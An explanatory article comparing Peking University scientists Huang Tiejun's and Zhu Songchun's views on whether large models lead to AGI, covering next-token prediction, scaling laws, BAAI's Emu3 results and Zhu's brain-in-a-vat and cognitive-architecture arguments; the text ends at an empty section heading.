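# Huang Tiejun and Zhu Songchun on whether large models lead to artificial general intelligence

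## Who are Huang Tiejun and Zhu Songchun, and what do they disagree about?

Huang Tiejun (黄铁军) and Zhu Songchun (朱松纯, often written Song-Chun Zhu) are computer scientists at Peking University. Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit institute that trains large models. Zhu founded and directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which takes a different approach. Both want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine whose abilities range as widely as a person's. Huang thinks the kind of model behind ChatGPT leads to AGI, and Zhu thinks it does not.

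Huang thinks that large models lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Zhu disagrees. In a 2026 interview with the Chinese science outlet The Intellectual (知识分子), published in English by Geopolitechs as *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*, Huang said that the field had found a technical path that works and that AGI already exists "to a certain extent". In *朱松纯两万字演讲*, a speech that The Intellectual published in July 2026, Zhu described "large model equals AGI" as a technical misjudgement that businesses had packaged to attract investment.

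### Two careers at one university

Huang discussed this question well before ChatGPT. In May 2017, as head of Peking University's computer science department, he sat on a conference panel in Beijing about whether to continue with data-driven deep learning or look elsewhere for general AI. The events site Huodongjia (活动家) published the transcript as *2017GAITC唇枪舌战* (2017).

Huang's titles at BAAI have changed. Cheng (2023) called him the institute's head in *Large models to be key infrastructure in future*, a China Daily interview from July 2023. He had given up the directorship by January 2025, when Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) listed him as founder and former director in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a survey from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). By 2026 he was BAAI's chairman, according to the news site Huanqiu (环球网) in *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界*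 (2026), its report on the institute's June conference. Wang Zhongyuan was by then the director.

Huang said in May 2025 that BAAI's task is "doing what universities can't do and what enterprises are reluctant to do", according to *Huang Tiejun* (2025), a notice from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab. As the lab's name suggests, his interests go beyond language models. He also directs a centre at the university that coordinates research on language, vision and robotics models and works with BAAI and other institutions (Peking University, *Center for Large model*).

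Zhu came to the question from computer vision, where he has won the Marr Prize, the field's highest award, three times. After a career in the United States, mostly at the University of California, Los Angeles, he returned to China in 2020 and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2021 he became the first dean of its new School of Intelligence. These dates come from IT Home (IT之家), in *北京通用人工智能研究院院长朱松纯：AI行业少不了文科生* (2026), which still listed him as dean of the school and director of BIGAI in July 2026. According to Hannas and colleagues, he founded BIGAI on the premise that language models built on big data are a dead end for human-level cognition. CGTN's *Artificial general intelligence representative of new quality productive forces* (2024) identified him as a member of the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference,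 the country's main political advisory body, which gives him a public platform that few researchers have.

The two men are colleagues, and Zhu was formally the senior in January 2025, when he was dean and Huang vice dean of the same institute. Peking University nevertheless lists Huang's large-model centre under "Centers for Artificial General Intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with Zhu's view of what such models can become.

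### The terms of the argument

A large model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Older AI systems followed rules that programmers had written. According to Hannas and colleagues, large language models usually have billions to trillions of parameters and are trained on terabytes of text. The text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most such models use the Transformer, a network design that Google engineers proposed in 2017 and that learns which tokens in a passage are relevant to which others.

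The training task is next-token prediction. Take the sentence "The kettle boiled, so she made tea." The model receives everything up to "made" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary: say 0.25 to "tea", 0.20 to "coffee" and next to nothing to "gravel". The text in fact continues with "tea". The training program scores the prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token, here −ln 0.25, or about 1.39, and then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the score. If the model later gives "tea" a probability of 0.5, the score drops to 0.69. Over a text of N tokens, training minimises the average

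L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the model's probability for it, given all the tokens before. To write new text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. Researchers call this procedure autoregressive, because each output becomes part of the next input.

A scaling law describes how L changes as models grow. The part of the error that training can remove tends to fall in proportion to N⁻ᵅ, where N now counts parameters, so long as data and computing power grow too. If α is 0.1, for example, ten times as many parameters remove about a fifth of that error. This regularity is about prediction error, not general intelligence. Zhu uses "scaling law" for a much stronger claim, that AGI will emerge by itself once data, parameters and computing power are large enough. One can accept the regularity and reject Zhu's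 version, and the argument is heated partly because both have the same name.

People can also have confidence in scaling and still expect today's designs to be replaced. Tsinghua AIR, Tsinghua University's AI industry institute, considers the scaling law a core element of large models and expects AGI within 15 to 20 years. It also expects that new technology may replace the Transformer and autoregressive training within five years.

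Zhu thinks large models lack a cognitive architecture, a fixed organisation of an agent's perception, memory, reasoning, goals and action. The designer of a cognitive architecture decides in advance which parts a mind needs and how they connect. With next-token training, the designer chooses only the network and the data, and any inner organisation the model has must form during training.

The Chinese name for the goal, 通用人工智能, has no settled English equivalent. A translator's note to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with Zhu from January 2025, gives two options. "Artificial general intelligence" implies a machine that resembles human cognition, while "general purpose artificial intelligence" implies only one that can do many kinds of things. The translators chose the second because, they say, Chinese writers usually mean broad capability. That meaning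 fits Huang but fits Zhu poorly. In July 2026, IT Home reported, Zhu told China's state broadcaster that general AI is in essence "making people" (造人).

### Statements from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The main statements that the two men have made since then run as follows.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Huang | Large models will become infrastructure for all of society, like water, electricity and coal | Cheng |
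| 2023 | Zhu | With Ma Yuxi, publishes "Brain in a Vat", on what language models lack for AGI | Hannas and colleagues |
| March 2024 | Zhu | AGI is typical of the "new quality productive forces" that Chinese policy promotes | CGTN |
| 2024 | Huang | Presents a staged timetable for AGI and its risks at BAAI's conference | Huanqiu |
| January 2025 | Zhu | The AGI race is also a struggle over the narrative, and stress on data, computing power and chips entrenches American dominance | CSET |
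| May 2025 | Huang | Technology, unlike science, needs material support and repeated trial and error | Peking University |
| 2026, after a February paper in *Nature* | Huang | Next-token prediction leads to AGI, and theory can follow | Geopolitechs |
| June 2026 | Huang | Models should go on to predict the next physical state, and AI needs structures stronger than the Transformer | Huanqiu |
| July 2026 | Zhu | The belief that large models or sheer scale will yield AGI is marketing | Zhu |

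Huang's claims grew bolder as results came in from BAAI's own experiments. In 2023 he was talking about an industry. By 2026 he could point to the *Nature* paper's model, Emu3, which BAAI had trained by next-token prediction on text, images and video. But according to Zhidongxi (智东西), in *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026), he told reporters in June that while language models already have a degree of generality, world models, the internal representations a robot would need to predict and plan, are at an early stage.

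Zhu's objections were technical in 2023 and have since become economic and political as well. In the July 2026 speech he recalled that in January 2025 he had questioned the route of big data, big computing power and big models, and he took the later turbulence in technology shares as confirmation. That turbulence is weak evidence about whether a given kind of model can reach AGI, because share prices can fall when investors have paid too much for a technology that works.

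### Whether the two have debated

Neither man is known to have publicly named or answered the other, and there is no record of them appearing together to discuss this question. Their "debate" is a contrast that others can draw between separate statements, some of them made years apart.

Huang and Zhu have come close to addressing each other. In the 2026 interview, Huang was asked about "many researchers" who deny that a system can be generally intelligent until someone explains how it works. He called this "a typical bookish mindset". The only such critic he named was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said that the Chinese model DeepSeek showed no new scientific progress.

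One passage in Zhu's speech reads more like a reply, though nothing in it shows that he had Huang in mind. Zhu complained that important AI conferences in China had in effect spread the American story about scale by inviting American experts to repeat it. He named no conference, but BAAI's would fit. Its star speakers in 2023 were Sam Altman of OpenAI and Geoffrey Hinton, the deep-learning pioneer, according to National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) in *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026). The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai would fit about as well. Xiaojing (晓静) noted in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏* (2026), an interview with Zhu for Tencent Tech, that large models and faith in the scaling law had dominated that conference for years, and that Zhu had stayed away almost entirely since 2019.

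Set side by side, the statements conflict on three matters, which are easy to run together.

The two men mean different things by AGI. Huang judges a system by the range of tasks it can do, while Zhu requires an agent whose own values drive it to explore and create.

They also disagree about whether next-token training is enough to produce artificial general intelligence. Huang believes it is, provided that the data include images, actions and scientific measurements as well as text. Zhu considers a language model a statistical pattern matcher that lacks real understanding and a grasp of causes, and he does not expect scaling it up to change that.

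Huang and Zhu also disagree about the order of work. Huang would build first and explain later, as the Wright brothers flew before aerodynamics was mature. Zhu starts with philosophy, then moves through a mathematical framework, models and algorithms to implementation.

A person could agree with Huang on one of these points and with Zhu on another. For instance, someone could consistently think that engineers should not wait for a theory and that a system without its own goals falls short of AGI. The disagreement over definitions matters most when interpreting evidence. A model that passes a harder test directly strengthens Huang's case, while Zhu can accept the result and still ask what drives the system.

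### Where they stand among Chinese scientists

The Beijing city government declined to choose between the two approaches. On 30 May 2023 it issued a policy on "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems", summarised by Hannas and colleagues, that could support both Huang's programme and Zhu's. Four items in its technical section support large models: algorithms, training data, evaluation, and basic software and hardware. A fifth calls for a basic theory of general AI and for "exploring new paths" to it, including brain-inspired intelligence and embodied intelligence, in which a system learns through a body that acts on its surroundings.

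Hannas and colleagues report strong scepticism among leading Chinese scientists that language models can reach general AI by themselves, but the sceptics differ considerably on what to do instead. Some would add to large models. Tang Jie, founder of the model developer Zhipu, thinks that the scaling law "still has a long way to go" but does not guarantee success, and he wants models embodied in the world. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu, would combine large models with first principles of physics and explicit stores of knowledge. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences goes further and believes that only a system that mirrors the structure of the human brain can reach general AI. Zhu also rejects the large model as the foundation, though he and Zeng would replace it with different things.

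The survey is better evidence that such doubts exist than of how common they are, because a search for defects tends to find critics. It collected statements by prominent scientists, then searched for papers from 2021 onwards on general AI and language models. The search found 78 papers, of which 15 were discarded as off topic. The survey picked out 24 of the remaining 63 as examples of research on the defects of language models. Zhu is a listed author of six of the 24, and Huang of none. Some Chinese academics argue the other way, including the linguist Yuan Yulin, who holds posts in Macau and at Peking University. His *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* (2025) argues that a model can rebuild an approximate picture of the world from the descriptions in its training text, including what people do with a table or how it feels to be hungry. It concludes that language models can lead to AGI.

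In the survey, Hannas and colleagues include Huang among those who want more than language models. They cite his view that scaling laws will continue to hold, but also his insistence that an AI must take in several kinds of sensory information in real time. They read him as wanting to integrate statistical models with brain-inspired and embodied AI. He sounds more single-minded in his 2026 interview, where he calls the autoregressive approach "the only universal path" for handling every kind of data. Yet in June of that year he was again asking for neural structures, and even body structures, more powerful than the Transformer. He is confident in autoregressive training, but he expects it to extend beyond text and the Transformer.

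## Why does Huang think large models lead to AGI?

### From three routes to one

In 2023 and 2024 Huang described three routes to AGI. The information model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of recorded data. The embodied model learns by reinforcement, acting in a real or simulated world and adjusting its behaviour in response to rewards. Brain emulation would copy the brain's evolved structure into a machine. Huang called what happens in large models "static emergence". Abilities appear that nobody programmed, but they come from a fixed body of data. The phrase implies a contrast with a brain, which keeps changing as it acts.

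By 2026 his view had hardened. In the interview that Geopolitechs translated, he says next-token prediction with a Transformer is the only general route. He now treats robot action, which used to have its own route, as another kind of data for the same model. He no longer offers brain emulation as an alternative, and he calls life science and brain science a "dark forest" whose principles people are only gradually discovering. He says he once thought a theory had to come before a machine, but eventually "liberated" himself from that idea.

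Huang's confidence rests partly on how he defines AGI. He cites Alan Turing's test, in which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell it from a person in conversation, and he thinks today's models have reached that level. The term AGI came later, in the 1990s by his account, and carried the stricter assumption that the machine would be aware of itself. Huang thinks that kind of AGI has not been achieved, or at least that the question is still open. If AGI means a system that can do a wide variety of tasks as people do, he thinks it already exists "to a certain extent" and now needs to cover a wider range of tasks.

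This definition has the advantage of being testable. But Huang also says that intelligence is infinitely complex and that any finite measurement shows only a small part of it. If so, good test scores cannot show how general a system is. He also does not say how wide the range of tasks must be before "to a certain extent" can be dropped.

### The argument from prediction

Huang starts from the claim that every intelligent system uses the past to infer the future. An animal decides from experience whether to flee, and people infer economic trends from old figures. If that is the basic function of intelligence, a machine practises intelligence by making predictions, whatever the subject.

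The machine also needs a structure that can learn. Huang compares the Transformer to DNA, and the training data to the environment whose pressure shapes an organism. Before 2018, he says, common methods gave each word a single representation based on the words that often appeared near it, so "bank" had the same representation in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A Transformer takes the rest of the passage into account. His example is *Dream of the Red Chamber*, the eighteenth-century Chinese novel, in which clues and their consequences lie dozens of chapters apart. A model has to use those connections to predict such a text well, so Huang denies that it merely counts word frequencies.

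OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives similar weight to prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he treats training a predictor as equivalent to training a compressor. In information theory, a token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so "tea" in the earlier example takes two bits at a probability of 0.25 and one bit at 0.5. Better prediction therefore shortens the file, and the only way to shorten the file is to find regularities in the data. Pachocki thinks that most of the other techniques in modern AI use the intelligence that this simple process creates.

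The tokens do not have to be words. If an encoder can turn pictures, video or a robot's movements into a sequence of discrete symbols, a Transformer can learn to predict that sequence too. Huang would also include measurements of atoms and molecules in the training data. When people say that scaling has reached its limits, he answers that only language data has run out. A robot that meets a wall, for example, must be able to identify whether it is concrete, wood or glass, and today's training data contain little about such properties. Since the world is infinitely complex, he expects scaling laws to hold for as long as people can supply deeper data about it.

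Huang's argument is weakest where it moves from prediction to choice. Huang says that intelligence makes reasonable predictions more likely, and then that it makes correct choices more likely. To choose correctly, an animal that foresees an attack must also prefer to survive it, and next-token training does not by itself determine what a machine should prefer.

The comparison with evolution is also loose. Evolution changes the structure of organisms, but engineers fix a Transformer's layout in advance, and training changes only the strength of its connections. A recording also doesn't respond to what the model does, so the model gets no feedback like the fall an animal takes when it misjudges a jump. Huang's embodied route of 2023–24 did include that kind of feedback.

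An infinitely complex world does not guarantee an affordable supply of data. Developers collected internet text cheaply because people had already written it for their own reasons, but somebody has to pay for molecular measurements to be made.

### Emu3 and Emu3.5

Huang's main evidence is Emu3, the model in the *Nature* paper. Wang, Zhang, Luo and colleagues first described the model in *Emu3* (2024). Huang is one of the paper's three senior leads, so his own institute ran this test of his thesis.

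Emu3 is a Transformer with 8 billion parameters, close in design to an ordinary language model, and BAAI trained it from scratch. It doesn't use diffusion, the method most image generators used at the time, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. It also doesn't use CLIP, a separately trained image encoder that most systems for answering questions about pictures joined to a language model. A program called a tokenizer first converts a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 32,768. It uses the same number for four frames of video, so a five-second clip at 24 frames a second takes 122,880 tokens, nearly filling the model's context window of 131,072.

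The comparison systems include SDXL, a diffusion model, and LLaVA-1.6, which uses CLIP. Wang and colleagues reported these scores among others:

| Test | What it measures | Emu3 | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Whether a picture matches a short prompt | 0.66 | SDXL 0.55; DALL-E 3 0.67; Stable Diffusion 3 0.74 |
| DPG-Bench | Whether a picture matches a long prompt | 80.6 | SDXL 74.65; DALL-E 3 83.5 |
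| FID on MSCOCO (lower is better) | Statistical distance from real photographs | 12.8 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 9.93; Transfusion 6.78 |
| VBench | Quality of generated video | 80.96 | OpenSora 1.2 79.76; Kling 81.85; Gen-3 82.32 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 687 | LLaVA-1.6 532 |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | 31.6 | LLaVA-1.6 35.1 |
| MMBench | General questions about images | 58.5 | LLaVA-1.6 67.4 |

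Emu3 outscored SDXL at image generation on GenEval, but it had an advantage because another model had expanded the short prompts for Emu3 and DALL-E 3 and not for SDXL. The team also asked people to judge pictures made from 100 prompts, with three voters for each, and Emu3 again ranked ahead of SDXL and level with DALL-E 3.

Emu3 had the fifth-highest total score of the fourteen systems on video. Its clips had the most movement, but it scored lowest on whether the people in them performed the action in the prompt. It could continue a two-second video for another eight seconds.

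Emu3 beat LLaVA-1.6 on seven of the fifteen understanding tests and lost on eight. Its wins were mostly on documents, charts and diagrams. These results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes Emu3 as surpassing LLaVA-1.6.

Huang says BAAI also converted Emu3 into a robot-control model that matched specialised robot models on CALVIN, a test in which a simulated arm must carry out a series of instructions in everyday language. He gave no scores in the interview. If the result is as he describes, it is the most important of these results for his argument, because action is least like text.

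Emu3 relies on slightly more than next-token prediction, despite the slogan "next-token prediction is all you need". BAAI trained the tokenizer separately to reproduce pictures accurately, but it still loses detail. On video at 512 by 512 pixels, the typical error was roughly 7 per cent of the brightness range. Many of the training captions came from captioning models that the team had tuned with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4V. After the shared training, the team tuned one version to generate images and video and another to answer questions about images.

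BAAI scaled the method up the following year with Emu3.5. The model has 34.1 billion parameters and learned from about 13 trillion tokens, mostly frames and transcripts from 63 million internet videos, or some 790 years of footage (Emu3.5 team, 2025). The team reported that it performed about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image at generating and editing pictures, and that an automated evaluator rated it higher at producing sequences that alternate text and pictures. Its prediction error on unfamiliar kinds of task also kept falling as the team used more computing power for training, which is what Huang would expect if scaling laws apply beyond language.

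He goes further and says that Emu3.5 begins to understand the dynamics and causal logic of the physical world. The training data make this doubtful for fast events. The team kept an average of 0.27 frames per second, about one every four seconds, but a cup that falls off a table reaches the floor in less than half a second. A model can learn the order of steps in a recipe from such data, but the data contain much less information about how things fall, bend or break.

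The Emu3.5 team also reintroduced diffusion. Predicting image tokens one at a time is slow, so the team adapted the trained model to predict them in parallel using a diffusion method, which made image generation about 20 times faster. A separate diffusion model fills in the frames between the predicted stills when the user wants continuous video. These are sensible engineering choices, and next-token prediction remains the basis of the training. But they are in some tension with Huang's complaint that an approach that needs special patches for each kind of data cannot be general.

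In 2024, many researchers doubted that a single training method for text, images and video could compete with specialised systems. Emu3 is good evidence that such a method can work, but it doesn't show that no other method would, and some alternatives do not appear to be failing. *Beyond Language Modeling*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, used Transfusion, which combines next-token prediction with diffusion, to train a single model. It found that some ability to model the world emerged from general training there too, and that vision needs far more data than language. Transfusion itself beat Emu3 on the photograph comparison in the table.

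### The aeroplane analogy

Huang uses the Wright brothers to answer critics who won't call a system intelligent until someone can explain it. He thinks denying that current models are intelligent because nobody can fully explain them is as absurd as denying that aeroplanes fly. He says people who wait for a complete theory might not build AI in 300 years.

This is a good answer to anyone who says theory must come first, since many machines worked before anyone could explain why. But it gives no reason to think that a particular machine will reach its goal. Inventors before the Wrights also built without a mature theory, and most of their machines never flew. The Wrights also did more than build and hope. In 1901 they made a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many small model wings, because they had found the published figures unreliable.

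The analogy also relies on an agreed test of success. Everyone at Kitty Hawk could see whether the aeroplane had left the ground, but the two sides here disagree about what counts as AGI. The comparison therefore persuades only people who already accept that a wide range of abilities is enough for AGI.

### Scale, algorithms and reinforcement learning

Huang says the priority now is "engineering and scaling". Models have improved enormously since 2023, and his case would be stronger if simple scaling of next-token prediction had caused most of that improvement.

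Large models have kept getting better at prediction. With his essay, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict company code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for the evaluation organisation METR that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the figures as confirmation that pretraining has not reached a limit. They support Huang against people who say scaling is finished, and suggest that he conceded too much about language, since code is text. But improvement in the models' measured abilities did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*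 (2026), and researchers disagree on why.

We can't tell from a falling error how much of the improvement came from size. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that were among the best in the world. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more from the same computing power, and that he no longer regards computing power as a sufficient guide to what a model can do. IT Home's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Claude models need. McCandlish said many recent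 gains came from better algorithms and not only from more computing power, though he still called computing power an important foundation for research.

Scale and algorithms are hard to separate because some methods are worthwhile only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design might save a tenth of the effort in a small training run but make a very large one four times as efficient, and a developer who had never built large models might discard it. Even so, Kaplan's account is hard to reconcile with the view that AGI will arrive by adding data, parameters and chips to a fixed recipe. It is easier to reconcile with Huang's view, since a better way to train a next-token predictor is still part of his route to AGI.

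Reinforcement learning raises a harder question for Huang. After next-token training, current models also attempt problems, receive a score and are adjusted towards whatever scored well. This trains them to succeed at a task, which can be quite different from predicting the likeliest continuation of a text. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's figures for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their prediction error after the first stage was almost identical, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was better at prediction than o3 but scored 137, while o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 149. Testing conditions varied, so the exact gaps should be treated with some caution.

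The timing of recent progress suggests the same thing. In a recent comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress on a broad index of benchmarks roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. The writer suspects that both speedups have the same cause. Others attribute the later one to AI agents that help with the programming.

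These models still produce one token at a time, and reinforcement learning would have little to work on without the knowledge they gained from prediction. The record since 2023 therefore supports Huang's choice of prediction as the foundation. It gives less support to the idea that prediction is enough, and BAAI itself added large-scale reinforcement learning to Emu3.5. In 2023–24 Huang assigned learning from recorded data and learning from reward to separate routes to AGI. The leading developers now use both in the same model, which his older scheme describes rather better than his newer one.

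## Why does Zhu think large models cannot lead to AGI?

Zhu made his fullest technical case against large models in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) argued that a language model can use words fluently without any connection to the things they stand for. They also described what a general intelligence would need, and collected test results to show how far GPT-4 fell short.

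### The brain in a vat

The title comes from a thought experiment that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1981. In it, a brain has always floated in a vat of nutrients, with its nerves connected to a computer. The computer sends the brain the signals it would receive from a body in an ordinary world, and adjusts them whenever the brain tries to move. It seems to the brain that it is eating, working and talking to friends.

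Putnam asked what such a brain would mean by the word "vat". He held that a word refers to a thing only through some causal contact with it, and this brain has had contact only with the computer's signals. So when it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it is not thinking about real brains or real vats. Putnam was arguing against sceptics who doubt that we can know there is an outside world.

Ma and colleagues apply the argument to language models. A model is trained on millions of sentences containing the word "cup" but has no experience of actual cups, so it lacks grounding, the connection between a symbol and what it stands for in the world. They think people overlook this because we readily find meaning in almost any grammatical sentence, even the linguist Noam Chomsky's deliberately meaningless "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously".

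Ma and colleagues also gave one GPT-4 session the remark "It is hot today" and let it talk to a second session. The two were soon thanking each other, and were still doing so several rounds later. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 lacks grounding, but it is weak evidence, because it is a single conversation and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be a courteous assistant. Two polite people with nothing to discuss might do much the same.

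Putnam's own work suggests a better reply to the main argument than GPT-4's conversation does. In 1975 he admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he said his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could. A model's training text comes from people who have seen elms, and Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer. The brains in Putnam's thought experiment have no such history, because in his version every thinking creature is in the vat and nobody outside ever wrote anything.

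Putnam might have disagreed. In the 1981 book he also argued that a machine that converses in text but has no senses doesn't refer to anything. Its designers had seen apples, but he thought that connection was too weak. The machine could have existed in a world without apples, and if all the apples vanished, it would go on talking about them as before. The first argument applies poorly to today's models, because without apples nobody would have written the sentences that shaped their parameters. The second applies to a model that has only its training text, but not to one that can read the news or receive camera images.

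Many models now also train on images and video, as Emu3 did. Ma and colleagues anticipated this and called static pictures and text "far from enough". They argue that what a cup is depends partly on what one can do with it, and that a child learns this by lifting cups, spilling from them and drinking. They propose that machines learn in a realistic simulated world where they can handle objects.

That proposal is hard to reconcile with the paper's title. A simulated cup is a pattern of signals from a computer, so an agent that learns among simulated cups is closer to Putnam's brain in a vat than a language model is. Zhu could answer that designers copied the cups from real ones, or that the agent may later control a robot. But a defender of large models can likewise answer that people wrote the text the models learn from, and that models can control robots too.

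### Learning by acting

The paper has another argument that doesn't depend on any theory of meaning. It begins with the Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that people who "know" something but don't act on it don't yet know it. Ma and colleagues connect his idea to experiments on how children discover causes.

The psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced these experiments in 2000. A machine lights up and makes a sound when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. If it lights up with a red block and a blue block on it, someone who only watches can't tell whether the red block, the blue block or both set it off, but a child who tries each block alone can find out. Ma and colleagues report that children who experimented more were better at predicting what would happen when someone added or removed an object. Zhu and others built a computer version in 2022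 and found that existing learning methods, including ones based on language models, did far worse than a simple, inefficient search.

This argument is stronger than the one from the vat, because observations alone often fit several causal explanations. But it is limited, because text contains many records of other people's experiments, and a reader can learn about causes from these without repeating them. Current models also go through reinforcement learning, and an agent that writes a program can run it to see whether it works. The argument therefore counts against pure next-token prediction on recorded data, the part of Huang's case that developers have already supplemented.

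### The four marks of AGI

Ma and colleagues say that a generally intelligent agent can perform unlimited tasks, generates new tasks for itself, has a value system that drives it to do so, and has a world model that guides its actions. They use Lego to illustrate the last two. The world model contains the kinds of brick and how they fit together, while the value system makes a castle worth building. The agent must then keep setting itself small tasks, such as finding the next brick.

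In the January 2025 interview that CSET translated, Zhu gave a shorter list that left out the world model. For the ability to generate tasks, he used a Chinese phrase translated as "seeing what needs to be done" (Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*). A household robot with this ability would wipe up spilt milk without being told to.

Ma and colleagues support the requirement of unlimited tasks with an argument against long lists of tests. If an agent is not generally intelligent when it can do N tasks, they say, there is no reason to think it becomes so when it can do N + 1. Any threshold would be arbitrary, so no finite number of tasks can amount to general intelligence.

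The argument has the same form as an ancient puzzle, which concludes that there are no heaps because one grain of sand is not a heap and adding a grain never turns a non-heap into a heap. Heaps do exist, so a vague boundary doesn't prove that nothing lies beyond it. The argument would also imply that people lack general intelligence, since they do only finitely many things in their lives. Doing infinitely many things isn't enough for general intelligence either, because a calculator with unlimited memory could do infinitely many different sums.

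A more modest version of the argument does work. General intelligence is a capacity, and completed tasks are only evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how the tester chose the tasks. If a system passes 300 tasks drawn at random from a large collection, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it would fail fewer than about 1 per cent of the rest. But nobody has a collection of all the tasks that life might present, and benchmarks are not random samples from one. Their questions may also have leaked into the training data, a problem Ma and colleagues raise. In July 2026 Zhu compared scaling to giving a student a pile of exam papers in advance, which does not produce general ability. These are good reasons to distrust a high score, but not to ignore success on a problem that nobody had solved before.

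### Animals, Everest and the moon

Zhu later argued more from architecture. He told Xiaojing in July 2026 that species differ in their cognitive architecture, and that no amount of data and training will take an animal beyond the limits of its own. He thinks large models likewise lack a stable world model, causal mechanisms, a system of goals and a structure of values, and that scaling them up will not provide these. Xiaojing also reports that in early 2024 Zhu drew a comparison between climbing Everest and reaching the moon. Each step up the mountain brings a climber closer to the moon, but climbing will never produce the rocket needed to get there.

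The premise about animals is sound. In the twentieth century, psychologists raised chimpanzees in human homes, and the chimpanzees did not learn to talk. Huang would probably accept the premise too, since he compares the Transformer to DNA. But although every architecture has some limit, we can't infer the Transformer's limit from the chimpanzee's.

Biology doesn't clearly favour Zhu on scale either. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has described it as a scaled-up primate brain. Other researchers put more weight on differences in how the brains are organised. Developers can also give a large model memory, tools or a different kind of training, whereas evolution can't make comparable changes to an animal quickly.

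The Everest comparison has the same gap. It illustrates the idea that large models have a ceiling below AGI, but anyone who thinks they have no such ceiling will reject the comparison. To use it as evidence, Zhu would have to name something that models will remain unable to do however much they are scaled. The 2023 paper came closest to naming one.

### The test results of 2023

Most of the results in the paper came from other researchers. The table gives some of GPT-4's.

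| Test | Task | GPT-4 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | Solve school competition problems | 44.7% with the best method | 28.7% with a plain prompt |
| Induction, ordinary words | Infer a rule from facts about named things | 52.5% | Logic program 57.1% |
| Induction, symbols | The same, with codes such as "e4" for the words | 9.3% | Random guessing 3.6% |
| Corr2Cause | Judge whether a causal claim follows from correlations | 29.1 (F1) | Random guessing 20.4 |
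| ARC | Infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it | 11.9% | GPT-3.5 3.3% |
| Only Connect | Sort 16 words into four hidden groups | 7 walls solved at best | People solved 285 of 494 |
| Codeforces | Programming contests | Rating of 392 | Below the 5th percentile |

The induction result is some of Zhu's best evidence. GPT-4 did nearly as well as a program built for logic when the words were familiar, but did badly when the researchers replaced them with codes and kept the logic the same. It seemed to rely on what the words suggested. The paper's claim that performance fell almost to chance is roughly true of induction but too strong for deduction. When GPT-4 had to work out what follows from given rules, its score fell only from 79.2 to 68.8 per cent, and guessing would have scored 50.1. People also find logic harder with abstract symbols than with familiar situations.

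GPT-4's F1 score on Corr2Cause is even less impressive than it looks, because it was less than three points above the 26.4 scored by an older model, GPT-3 Curie. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. Curie found every true case, but its precision was no better than if it had answered "yes" to everything.

Ma and colleagues also checked a claim that GPT-4 could solve a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. The earlier test had used a simplified version. On the original, GPT-4 guessed the right function but gave an invalid proof.

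### What later models can do

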